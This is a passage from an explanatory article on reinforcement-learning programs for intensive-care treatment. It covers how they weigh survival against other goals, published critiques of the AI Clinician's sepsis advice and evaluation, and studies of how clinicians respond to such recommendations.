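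Although Q is on the frontier, no weight selects it. P scores higher than Q when w is below 1.5, and R does when w is above 1, so at least one of them always beats Q. On the graph, a straight line from R to P passes through 80% survival at 8 days, just above Q. Where the frontier dips below such a line, it is *non-convex*, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects the policies in the dip. A designer who only adjusts the weight will therefore miss Q, even if most families would prefer it to P or R.

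A hospital that cared only about averages would not need Q, because it could toss a coin for each patient to choose between P and R. That would give 80% survival and the same 8-day average stay. But few doctors would choose a treatment that way, and every patient would still get one of the extremes.

### Working out the answer for every weight

The idea of leaving the weights open predates most ICU programs. *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) applied it to schizophrenia drugs, which relieve symptoms but often cause weight gain, using data from an 18-month randomised trial called CATIE. The method calculates the best treatment for every possible weight and shows which range of weights favours each drug. With treatments A and B from the introduction, a patient would only have to decide whether preventing a death was worth more than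 7.5 complications.

For patients with moderate symptoms who had not tolerated their first drug, olanzapine was best when weight gain counted for little and ziprasidone when it counted for a lot, with risperidone in between. Quetiapine was never best. The team then multiplied the body-weight score by 50. The drugs stayed in the same order, but the ranges of settings where olanzapine and risperidone were best shrank almost to nothing. At a setting of 0.5, which looks like an even balance, one unit of body weight now counted as much as 50 units of symptoms.

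*Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) addresses the problem that policy Q illustrates. The earlier method used weighted sums, so two extreme drugs could eliminate a moderate one. It also assumed that patients' priorities never change, although someone who has just gained 15 kg may start to care more about weight. The new method keeps every drug on the Pareto frontier and allows priorities to change. One version also keeps drugs that are only slightly worse, since a doctor may have a reason to prefer one, such as the patient's allergy to the alternative.

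The average number of recommended drugs rose from 2.26 to 4.14 out of five, and to 4.30 in the version that ignores small differences. That gives the doctor more freedom, but a tool that rules out fewer than one of the five drugs on average offers little guidance. CATIE involved at most two treatment decisions, whereas a 72-hour sepsis record has 18, and with both methods computation can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

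### An adjustable program for intensive care

Newer programs avoid much of this computation by taking the weights as an input, so one trained model can give different advice for different weights. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) tested three of them on MIMIC-IV, a successor to the MIMIC-III database, with survival and a shorter stay as the two goals.

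They favoured PEDA DT, which adapts a method from *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023). PEDA DT treats a hospital stay as a sequence and predicts the next treatment from the record so far, the desired outcome and the weights. Zhu and colleagues trained their models on examples labelled with the preferences behind them. Hospital records have no such labels, because they show what a clinician did but not how much the clinician valued a free bed. The other two adjustable programs were versions of Conservative Pareto Q-Learning, a Q-value method.

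For comparison, Bansal and Sharma used three programs that ignore the setting. Behaviour cloning (BC) copies clinicians, while CQL and DDQN learned from a reward that weighted the two goals equally. They scored all six programs at eleven settings, using two off-policy methods. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) is a form of the patient reweighting described in the introduction, and fitted Q evaluation (FQE) learns Q-values for the program being tested.

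| Weight on survival | WIS: PEDA DT | WIS: best fixed program | FQE: PEDA DT | FQE: best fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.904 (BC) | 0.588 | 0.601 (BC) |
| 0.2 | 0.746 | 0.883 (CQL) | 0.612 | 0.587 (BC) |
| 0.4 | 0.560 | 0.883 (CQL) | 0.608 | 0.572 (BC) |
| 0.6 | 0.912 | 0.883 (CQL) | 0.572 | 0.571 (DDQN) |
| 0.8 | 0.912 | 0.883 (CQL) | 0.555 | 0.572 (DDQN) |
| 1 | 0.913 | 0.883 (CQL) | 0.529 | 0.574 (DDQN) |

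Bansal and Sharma conclude that PEDA DT is more flexible than the fixed programs, but their results only weakly support this. An adjustable program should have its largest advantage at extreme weights, because CQL and DDQN were trained for a middle weight. But at a weight of 1, PEDA DT scored the same under FQE as copying clinicians (0.529) and lower than DDQN. Under WIS, PEDA DT scored highest at every weight from 0.6 upwards, but its lead was at most 0.03, and the confidence intervals for its scores were between 0.27 and 0.77 wide.

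The WIS results may also be unreliable, because CQL scored 0.883 at all eleven settings. CQL's policy is the same at every setting, so its score could stay constant only if its WIS estimates for survival and length of stay were identical. The FQE estimates were 0.502 and 0.590. Perhaps WIS relied on a few records in which the two rewards happened to be equal.

Each score for PEDA DT combines the two goals, so the results do not show whether a higher weight on survival led to higher survival. To show that, Bansal and Sharma would need to estimate survival and length of stay separately at each setting of the weights. They also give no formula for the length-of-stay reward. If it only counts days, an early death would score as well as an equally early discharge.

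### Who sets the preference at the bedside?

Bansal and Sharma expect clinicians to set the weights when using the program. A doctor who enters 0.7 for survival and 0.3 for length of stay would need to know how many ICU days those weights make equal to one death. That number depends on the scales of the two rewards, as it did when Lizotte and colleagues multiplied body weight by 50. Length of stay is also largely the hospital's concern, so the doctor would be deciding how much of each patient's chance of survival to give up to free a bed sooner.

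*Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (2026) describes a ventilator system that doesn't require anyone to enter a number. Clinicians select their own ID and accept or reject the proposed settings. The system revises rejected proposals, and when a clinician accepts one, it updates its record of that clinician's preferences. This is much easier to use, but the advice for the same patient could change when the shift changes. The system also learns the doctor's preferences, so it doesn't resolve the earlier objection that the patient's values should count.

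### Offering several treatments of similar value

Clinicians can also apply their own priorities without weighting the goals if the program gives them a short list of treatments. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) built a sepsis program that is rewarded only for survival but recommends every dose combination that is nearly as good as the best. A doctor can then choose among them based on factors the reward leaves out, such as side effects or the patient's wishes. The program builds each list so that the expected return stays within a set margin of the best possible, even if the doctor picks the worst listed option at every later step.

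The team used records of 20,940 patients from MIMIC-III and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. With a 5% margin, half of the patient states had more than one recommended treatment. The estimated return fell from 91.6 to 84.3 under one off-policy method and from 92.2 to 89.7 under another, compared with 73.1 for clinicians.

The margin also sets an exchange rate, because it determines how much of a patient's chance of survival a doctor may give up for other goals. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. Ignoring discounting, a patient with a 90% chance of survival has a value of 80, so a 5% margin is 4 points, or two percentage points of survival. For a patient with a 60% chance, the margin is only half a percentage point. Tang and colleagues wanted a smaller margin for sicker patients, since a loss that a stable patient can absorb might be devastating to an unstable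 one. But the exact size depends on the arbitrary choice of a score for death. If death scored 0 instead of −100, the best policy would be the same, but the margins would grow to 4.5 and 3 percentage points.

Sicker patients had fewer alternatives in the study, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of dose matters more for them. That may be true, but the margin shrinks as patients get sicker, so their lists of alternatives would tend to get shorter anyway.

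Some lists would give doctors little guidance because, for certain patients, the program treated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to no treatment. The team suggests that these patients were so ill that both options led to similar outcomes. The usual link between high doses and severe illness may also have misled the program.

In *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023) had the program shortlist doses before choosing one. It first removed doses that looked poor under a wide range of weights for survival, SOFA and lactate, then chose among the rest on 90-day survival alone. SOFA and lactate can therefore rule out a treatment but cannot outweigh survival in the final choice. In a simple sepsis simulator, raising the weight on intermediate rewards from 0.1 to 1 cut an ordinary program's return from 2 to −8, while the pruned version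 stayed stable.

On 20,912 real ICU stays, moderate pruning left about 12 of the 25 dose combinations, and these included the clinician's actual choice 83% of the time. Strict pruning left about four and included the clinician's choice 49% of the time, so about half the time it removed that choice before the remaining doses were compared on survival alone. Strict pruning had the best estimated return, 66 compared with 51.9 for clinicians, but with a standard error of 19 the difference could easily be due to chance.

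### A limit on harm implies a price

Many clinicians would find it easier to say "no more than 20% of patients should have this complication" than to give a weight. A *constrained* program takes such a limit directly. It maximises one return while keeping the expected total of each harm below a ceiling:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected harm ≤ limit

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* applies this to sepsis and adds a second limit on how often the policy reaches situations that the records do not cover. The study reports a 78% reduction in estimated mortality compared with clinicians, which is as hard to believe as the benefit reported for VentAI.

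A limit on complications implies a trade-off between deaths and complications, which changes with the limit. Suppose an invented treatment C (73% survival, 5% complications) is added to treatments A (80% and 30%) and B (78% and 15%). With a 20% limit on complications, the best policy gives A to a third of patients and B to the rest. Raising the limit by one percentage point would let the program move one patient in 15 from B to A, which would raise survival by 0.133 percentage points. A and B tied in the weighted sum at the same value, 0.133, so a 20% limit implies that one death equals 7.5 complications. With a 10% limit, the best policy splits patients evenly between B and C. Raising that limit by one percentage point would raise survival by 0.5 points, so one death equals only two complications.

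| Limit on complications | Best policy | Survival | Complications equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | One-third A, two-thirds B | 78.7% | 7.5 |
| 10% | Half B, half C | 75.5% | 2 |

Some algorithms calculate the weight on harm explicitly. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that multiplies the harm by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward, as a weighted sum does. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the weight according to how far the harm is from a limit the designers chose. If the designers published the final weight, clinicians could check whether they agreed with it.

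Once the complication rate is below the limit, a program gets no reward for reducing it further. If the limit is 20%, for example, training would favor a policy with slightly better survival and a 19% complication rate over one with a 5% complication rate. Because the limit usually applies to the average over all patients, a program can also meet it while exposing some of them to much higher risks.

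Designers can also take their limits from past practice. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) places a separate safety constraint on each goal when improving on the policy in the records. If clinicians had always used A, a rule against doing worse on any goal would exclude B, because B lowers survival by two points. Nobody has to choose a weight, but the starting point is the balance clinicians struck in the past, whether or not it was a good one.

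### Ranking the goals

A strict, or *lexicographic*, ranking puts survival first and considers complications only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that such a ranking often cannot be written as a single reward, because no reduction in complications can make up for any loss of survival. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) developed a way to infer such rankings from people's decisions in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, with examples inspired by cancer treatment and organ transplants.

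A strict ranking of survival above complications would favor a treatment with 80.0% survival and 30% complications over one with 79.9% survival and no complications. Estimated survival rates are almost never exactly equal, so complications would hardly ever affect the choice. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore allows a tolerance for each goal. The program keeps every policy whose survival rate is within the tolerance of the best, then picks the one with the fewest complications.

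With a tolerance of one percentage point, the program chooses A over B. With two points it chooses B, but it would also choose a treatment with 78% survival and 29% complications over A. That choice would lose two more lives per hundred patients to avoid one complication, and a weighted sum with a sensible weight would never favor it.

Hao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VentAgent*, used language models to settle conflicts between goals. In their system for simulated ARDS patients, separate agents generate arguments for lung protection, oxygenation and acid-base balance, and a coordinator makes the final choice. The team calls the reduction of clinical goals to a single number "fundamentally flawed" and reports better safety and stability than ordinary RL. The system also writes out its reasons, which a clinician can check.

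The system still contains many of the judgments that a weighted sum needs. Its score for acid-base balance is a weighted sum of terms for pH, carbon dioxide and breathing rate, and carbon dioxide counts only when pH is above a threshold. When the lungs are stiff, the coordinator puts pressure limits ahead of correcting pH. Clinicians may well agree with that priority, but how strictly it is applied in each case depends on how the language model interprets its instructions.

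### The cost of leaving the choice open

An adjustable program needs good evidence about more treatments than a fixed one does. If the user can move the weight from survival towards a shorter stay, the records must contain enough patients whose doctors favoured each goal. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps its policies close to the recorded actions because value estimates are unreliable for other actions. This makes the advice safer but limits how much changing the weight can alter it. If all the clinicians in a database made much the same trade-off, no algorithm can learn from their records what a very different trade-off would achieve.

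An adjustable program is also harder to evaluate. With two goals, a fixed program needs two estimates, while an adjustable program with eleven settings needs 22. With that many estimates, some settings will look good by chance. Rescoring policies under several weights, as in cross-OPE, shows whether a policy depends on one particular weight, but not whether each setting delivers the balance the user asked for.

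Clinicians have little time to compare options at the bedside. IntelliLung advises on six ventilator settings every hour, and if it offered two acceptable values for each, the clinician would face 64 combinations. A doctor treating a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing cannot study a frontier, and will probably take the first option or leave the weights at their default. In that case, whoever chose the default still decides how the goals are weighted.

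A hospital could avoid some of this by choosing a point on the frontier before any patient arrives. A committee of clinicians and former patients could compare how many deaths and ICU days P, Q and R would each mean, and choose one as the default. The program would then be as rigid as one with fixed weights, but the committee could choose Q, and it would have seen the consequences of its choice before making it.

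## What did reviewers find wrong with the learned policies?

A hospital committee can choose well between policies only if the predicted deaths and ICU days for each one are roughly right. Since 2018, several teams have used hospital records to check such predictions and the treatments the policies recommend. They found policies that recommended withholding treatment from the sickest patients, and estimates based on a few dozen short stays. Better reward weights would not have fixed most of these faults.

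### Three causes of the same bad advice

Suppose a program advises giving neither fluid nor a vasopressor to a patient with sepsis whose mean arterial pressure is 48 mmHg. Almost no clinician would agree. Suppose also that 40% of such patients survive with a vasopressor and 20% without one. The program could still reach this advice in three ways.

The reward may encode the wrong goal. Suppose survival adds 15 points, death subtracts 15, and each four-hour step on a vasopressor subtracts 0.5. Suppose also that 18 steps on the drug, which subtract 9 points in total, raise the chance of survival from 20% to 40%. Without discounting, the expected total is −12 points with treatment and −9 without it, so the program withholds the drug even though its survival estimates are exactly right.

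There may be too few records to support the estimate. Suppose the reward counts only survival, 40% of treated patients in the records survived, and just four patients out of 1,000 went untreated. If each of those four had a 20% chance of surviving, there is an 18% chance that at least two of them did. The recorded survival rate without treatment would then be 50% or more, making no treatment look better than treatment. A program that chooses the option with the highest estimated value in each of several hundred patient states will pick up many flukes like this.

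The state may leave out something the clinician saw. Suppose staff left 200 of the 1,000 patients untreated because they could see that these patients were well and their pressure sensors were faulty, and 190 of them survived. The database records a pressure of 48 for them, as it does for patients in shock. The learned policy would then wrongly advise against treating patients in shock, even though the reward is right and the data include plenty of untreated patients. Statisticians call this *confounding*, which occurs when a factor that the comparison does not account for influences both the treatment and the outcome.

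The last two causes overlap. The designers can add a normal arm-cuff reading to the state if a nurse charted it, but if nobody wrote it down, the records can't support the estimate, however many patients they cover.

A large enough penalty for leaving low blood pressure untreated would remove the bad advice in all three cases, so removing it this way doesn't show that the reward caused it.

### Little treatment for the sickest patients

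Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues reported advice of this kind in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They trained a program on the records of 19,275 ICU patients with sepsis and rewarded it only for survival. It tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The records contained no comparable untreated patients, so the program overrated minimal treatment. The error came from the records, because the reward already penalised every death.

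Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote both this paper and the AI Clinician paper, which appeared a few months later.

A second experiment produced bad advice for a different reason from the three above. When the program could decide only whether to intubate, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because that was the only way it could provide more care to patients who needed it. The excess disappeared once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

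The team also tested how much the policy depended on the way patients' measurements were grouped. They sorted the measurements into 100 groups, trained a policy, and repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. The patients and the reward were the same throughout, so a clinician who objected to one of these policies could not have traced the problem to the treatment goals in the reward.

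### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

If a learned policy recommends a single dose for each state, a reweighted off-policy estimate excludes any patient who received a different dose even once. This weakens a check that is meant to detect bad recommendations before they reach patients.

Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of only 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data contributed to the estimate for the learned policy. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose, which is as close to past practice as a fixed rule can get, only 167 patients contributed.

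The patients who remain can also be unrepresentative. Under one reweighting method, the policy that appeared best was to give no fluid or vasopressor to anyone. The only patients whose treatment matched it had needed neither, and they were at low risk to begin with.

Estimates from a model of how patients change varied less but were far too optimistic. With this study's rewards of ±100 and discount factor of 0.95, the value would be about 50 if every patient survived a stay of average length. The model's estimate was around 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave in little more than a day.

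Some studies had used a simpler check, plotting mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the program recommended. They took it as support for the program if mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for policies of random doses and no treatment, and both curves had the same U shape as the program's. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses were so small compared with the largest doses that the gap was close to the dose the patient had received, and sicker patients receive higher doses.

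Komorowski and colleagues, who had published such plots for the AI Clinician, later pointed out another weakness. The plots averaged the gaps over each patient's stay, so if a patient received a litre too much fluid and then a litre too little, the treatment counted as matching the advice perfectly.

The same problems appear in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), which compared several policies on 500 patients from MIMIC-III. For any policy that departed from clinicians' habits, the reweighted estimate effectively relied on very few patients. A policy of random doses had a negative value under a method that combines reweighting with a model, but a positive value under fitted Q evaluation. Because these two standard methods gave opposite signs for random dosing, a small lead for a learned policy under either one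 is weak evidence that the policy is better.

Gottesman and colleagues recommended that designers stay close to what doctors already do and report how many patients each estimate is actually based on. They also suggested that programs offer several doses in each state, which would let more patients count toward each estimate and leave the final choice to the clinician.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

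*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues at Emory University, 2019) is the best-known critique of a single system. The AI Clinician's developers had built 500 versions of their model and reported that in most of them, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians. Jeter and colleagues found it hard to believe that septic patients would do better on average without treatment, and suspected a fault in the model or the evaluation.

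In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues explained that the evaluation discards every patient who received either drug, so the no-drug score describes only the healthiest patients. They denied that the same bias had inflated the AI Clinician's score. If it had, they argued, the program would mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommends vasopressors more often than clinicians do.

The first part of this reply is convincing, but the second is inconclusive. The program learned its doses from a model of how patients move between states. Reweighting was used afterwards to score the finished policies and help choose one, so the doses are little evidence of whether the scoring was biased. A policy that recommends plenty of vasopressor is also scored on the patients whose treatment matched it, and these patients can be as unusual as the ones who needed no drugs.

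Komorowski and colleagues also defended the program against the criticism that it recommended untested treatments. In 513 of its 750 patient states, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended doses, which leaves 237 states where 5% or fewer had. The 5% threshold also does little to make the evaluation reliable, because the evaluation needs whole sequences of matching doses. If each step had an independent 5% chance of matching, only one patient in 3.2 million would match the advice five times in a row.

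Jeter and colleagues had also asked for evidence that the model fitted the data. The developers simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the 22.5% in the records. The model therefore fitted outcomes well under the treatment patients had actually received, but this can't show what would happen to patients who received other doses.

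Jeter and colleagues built their own version of such a program to see what it would recommend. They used records from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, divided into one-hour steps. About 40% of these patients had died, while the best learned policy had an estimated value corresponding to a mortality of about 30%. Yet for one patient, the policy recommended no treatment during several hours when mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg.

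Komorowski and colleagues objected that the criticism relied on one hand-picked patient and a different model, trained on a small and unusually sick group. They added that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. They wrote that something outside the data probably explained that decision, and that perhaps the patient should not have been in the training data.

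Any of the three causes could explain this patient's chart. Jeter and colleagues partly blamed the reward, because a program rewarded only for 90-day survival gets no direct credit for correcting blood pressure. But the records may have contained too few similar patients who went untreated. Or the doctors may have known something that the program could not take into account, such as a decision to stop active treatment. Adding a reward for normal blood pressure would have changed the program's advice in each case, and in the last case the program would have recommended treatment that the patient may not have wanted.

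The two teams also disagreed about giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues considered this harmful and warned that nothing prevented the AI Clinician from doing it. The developers answered that the program's strategy was to use low doses more widely, with less fluid, and that this might suit patients at any stage of sepsis. They cited a trial in which early norepinephrine brought shock under control more often. But that trial was about septic shock, so it offers little support for giving vasopressors to patients who are not in shock.

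The system's readiness for clinical use was less disputed. Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients.

### Four unsafe situations

Some of the same developers then worked with safety engineers at the University of York to measure how often the advice was dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, had expert clinicians help define four situations in which a particular decision would be unsafe. Two of them use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is. The team then counted how often clinicians had made each decision in MIMIC-III:

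| Situation (pressures in mmHg) | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 53.7% of 29,089 occasions |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Mean arterial pressure 55 or below, CVP 5 or below | No fluid | 54% of 661 |
| Mean arterial pressure 75 or above, CVP 15 or above, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 37.4% of 9,409 |

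The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians in every situation except the third, where the difference could have been due to chance. Over all 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the program recommended 20,079.

The team then changed the reward to subtract 30 points for each unsafe decision, a figure they found by trial and error, and retrained the program. The new version recommended 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than clinicians had made but only 6% fewer than the original program had recommended.

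This is a small change for such a large penalty. If survival and death were still worth +100 and −100, the 30-point penalty equals a difference of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival, ignoring discounting. The way the original program groups patients may explain the small change. If only one patient in ten in a group has a pressure below 55, the average penalty for leaving the group untreated is 3 points, which a modest difference in estimated survival can outweigh. In that case, the extra treatment caused by a still larger penalty would go mostly to the other nine patients. Describing patients in finer detail would address the problem more directly.

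Festor and colleagues conclude that the program became safer without losing much performance. The claim about performance rests on off-policy estimates that are hard to accept. The original policy scored 99.5, the new one 90 and the clinicians 0. A score of 99.5 means that almost everyone survives, and 0 means that half of the patients die, yet fewer than one in five had died in the original study's MIMIC-III data.

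The safety counts also come from the data used in training, and they measure what the penalty was designed to reduce. No one checked whether patients fared worse after the decisions labelled unsafe. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients with low SOFA scores, low lactate and no sedation, so they may reasonably have tolerated it in people who were otherwise well. The team acknowledges that some patients near the end of life probably remained in the data, and that a patient with bleeding around the brain may need an abnormally high blood pressure. The definitions of "unsafe" can therefore leave out information the clinician had, just as a program's patient states can.

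One of the main worries of Jeter and colleagues was a moderate dose of vasopressor for a patient with normal blood pressure, but none of the four situations covers this. The retrained program recommended low-dose vasopressors more often than the original.

### Doses paired with the wrong four hours

A more basic fault concerns the order of events. Shengpu Tang of Emory University, who had earlier led the study of near-equivalent sepsis doses, described it with Jiayu Yao, Jenna Wiens and Sonali Parbhoo in *Off by a beat*, which appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. The usual method takes the measurements in a four-hour window as the patient's state and the drugs given in the same window as the action. An invented morning shows what can go wrong:

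1. At 8:00, a patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 mmHg, and the doctor starts norepinephrine.
2. The drug works, and the next three hourly readings are 66, 74 and 78.
3. The software averages the four readings and records a state with a pressure of 67.
4. It pairs this state with norepinephrine, because the patient received the drug in the same window.
5. The program learns that doctors give norepinephrine at a pressure of 67, although this doctor gave it at 50.

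The state therefore contains the effect of the treatment it is supposed to explain. The program learned from states that included measurements taken after the dose, but at the bedside at noon, it has only the measurements taken before noon.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses the corrected order, pairing the measurements from one window with the treatment given in the next. For example, readings from 8 am to noon are paired with doses from noon to 4 pm.

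The flaw comes from how the data were prepared. The records contain the right times, and no choice of reward would correct the pairing. This is almost the reverse of the faulty-sensor example, because here the state includes something the clinician had not yet seen. Ordinary off-policy evaluation is also unlikely to reveal the flaw, since researchers usually prepare the test records the same way as the training records.

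Jeter and colleagues had described nearly the same sequence in 2019, in which blood pressure falls, a vasopressor restores it, and the four-hour summary shows a patient with normal pressure on a vasopressor. They attributed the problem to long time steps. Komorowski and colleagues conceded in reply that four hours was "quite coarse" but called it a compromise with the available data. Shorter steps would reduce the error, but some of it would remain as long as the state and the action came from the same window.

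Even after the order is corrected, long steps can pair a treatment with outdated readings. If a patient's blood pressure collapses at 12:30 and the doctor responds at once, the corrected data pair that response with the normal readings from before noon. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same MIMIC-III patients. Under one of their two training methods, the programs with one-hour and two-hour steps did best and were the most stable, but the other method gave a different pattern. Short steps make the evaluation harder. An 80-hour record has 20 four-hour steps but 80 one-hour steps, so the reweighting must multiply four times as many ratios. Sun and Tang capped the weights so that a few patients would not dominate the result.

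Fixed time steps may cause problems even when the order of events is right. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulation study from 2026, found that programs trained on data with a regular schedule adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular times, as they do on a ward. Retrospective tests on data with the same regular schedule did not detect this weakness.

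### When stopping treatment looks like good practice

Decisions to stop life support also leave misleading patterns in the records. As a dying patient's lactate climbs, family and doctors may agree on comfort care, and the vasopressor dose then falls. Many databases do not label these decisions. The share of ICU deaths that follow withdrawal of life support has ranged from 0% to 84% across studies, so the problem's size probably varies greatly between hospitals.

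In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) looked for this pattern in two programs trained on MIMIC-III, MedDT and HCT-RL. MedDT learned to predict clinicians' doses from a patient's measurements and previous doses. HCT-RL was not given the previous doses and gave less weight to common decisions. MedDT scored better on the usual measures, with a prediction error of 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and a slightly higher estimated value (65.3, compared with 63.4).

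The researchers then replaced the lactate readings in real patient records with 15 levels from low to very high, leaving everything else unchanged. As lactate rose, HCT-RL increased treatment by about 10%, while MedDT reduced it by about 15%, then reversed part of that reduction at the highest levels. In a second test, they lowered blood pressure, either alone or while also raising heart rate and lactate. For patients from MIMIC-IV, MedDT recommended less vasopressor when all three worsened than when only blood pressure did.

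Ren and Liao plausibly attribute MedDT's behaviour to comfort care, but they had no labels to confirm this. Changing lactate alone may also create patients unlike any in the records, and a program can respond to them erratically for reasons unrelated to comfort care. HCT-RL differed from MedDT in several ways, including extra weight on decisions in which doctors gave a drug, so it's unclear from the comparison which change helped.

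If the explanation is right, the program lacked the goal of care, which the doctors and the family knew. Adjusting the reward would not supply it. A penalty for reducing vasopressors as lactate rises would make MedDT pass the test, but it would also lead the program to recommend more drugs for patients who had chosen comfort care.

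## What do clinicians do when shown the advice?

Clinicians could stop much of this bad advice from reaching a patient if they recognised it and felt free to reject it. Since 2023, researchers in Britain and the United States have used written cases and a simulated ward to test how intensive care clinicians respond to a program's advice. The clinicians stopped most of the plainly dangerous advice, often followed only part of a recommendation, and rarely questioned the goal behind it.

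### Taking part of the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician on MIMIC-IV records and watched 24 ICU clinicians use it, 15 of them senior doctors. Each clinician thought aloud while working through four real cases and decided whether to raise, lower or maintain the patient's fluid and vasopressor doses. For the first case they had no advice, and for the second they had a written recommendation. For the third, they also saw a chart of the measurements that had most influenced how the program classified the patient. For the fourth, they saw a ranking of five possible treatments, with colours showing how often clinicians had used each one.

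The clinicians chose exactly what the program advised about 42% of the time with each display, compared with 33% when they had no advice. Each percentage comes from 24 decisions, so the difference is two decisions. For two of the four patients, the program's advice also matched what most senior doctors chose without its help, so many of the clinicians' matching choices would probably have been the same without the advice.

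The recordings revealed more than these percentages. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups:

| Group | Clinicians | Response to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never changed a decision because of it |
| Negotiate | 12 | Sometimes took one part and changed or postponed another |
| Consider | 3 | Took each recommendation whole or not at all |
| Rely | 2 | Took at least part of every recommendation |

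One clinician in the "negotiate" group had no real objection to a small dose of norepinephrine, but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. This would be a rejection in a simple count of accepted and rejected recommendations. Seniority did not explain the groups, since both clinicians who relied on the program were senior doctors, as were five of the seven who ignored it.

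Explanations changed the clinicians' opinions more than their decisions. On a seven-point scale, they rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart than with words alone, but they did not agree with it more often. They also found the cases harder when they saw the ranking than when they had no advice. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness may account for some of these differences.

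### How far the doses moved

Nagendran, Festor and co-workers, who included developers of the AI Clinician, measured the effect on doses. For *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), they asked 86 ICU doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour in 16 cases each, the first four of them for practice. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's suggested doses, or those doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, which allowed the team to compare their prescriptions:

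| Extra information | Average difference in fluid (mL/hour) | Average difference in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI advice | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI advice with an explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

(A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result.)

The table counts increases and decreases alike, so its figures include ordinary disagreement between doctors as well as the effect of the information. That disagreement may be large, because the team could not rule out chance as the explanation for the 70 mL difference seen with other doctors' doses. The AI advice may therefore have changed prescriptions by much less than 90 mL an hour. The results are also weak evidence that doctors trust a program more than their colleagues, because the AI and the other doctors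 suggested different doses and had fairly similar effects.

Adding an explanation made no clear difference, and the doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the advice more closely. Each explanation listed the five measurements that best matched the patient to one of the program's 750 groups, and some doctors commented that these measurements made little physiological sense. The explanations did not show why a dose was best for that group, so a doctor could not tell from them what the dose was meant to achieve or what was given up to achieve it.

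Doctors' prescriptions varied more when the advice was higher than their usual dose and less when it was lower. Perhaps doctors disagree more about the risks of extra treatment than about the risks of holding back. The difference may also arise simply because doses cannot fall below zero and so have less room to vary when they are low.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated unit

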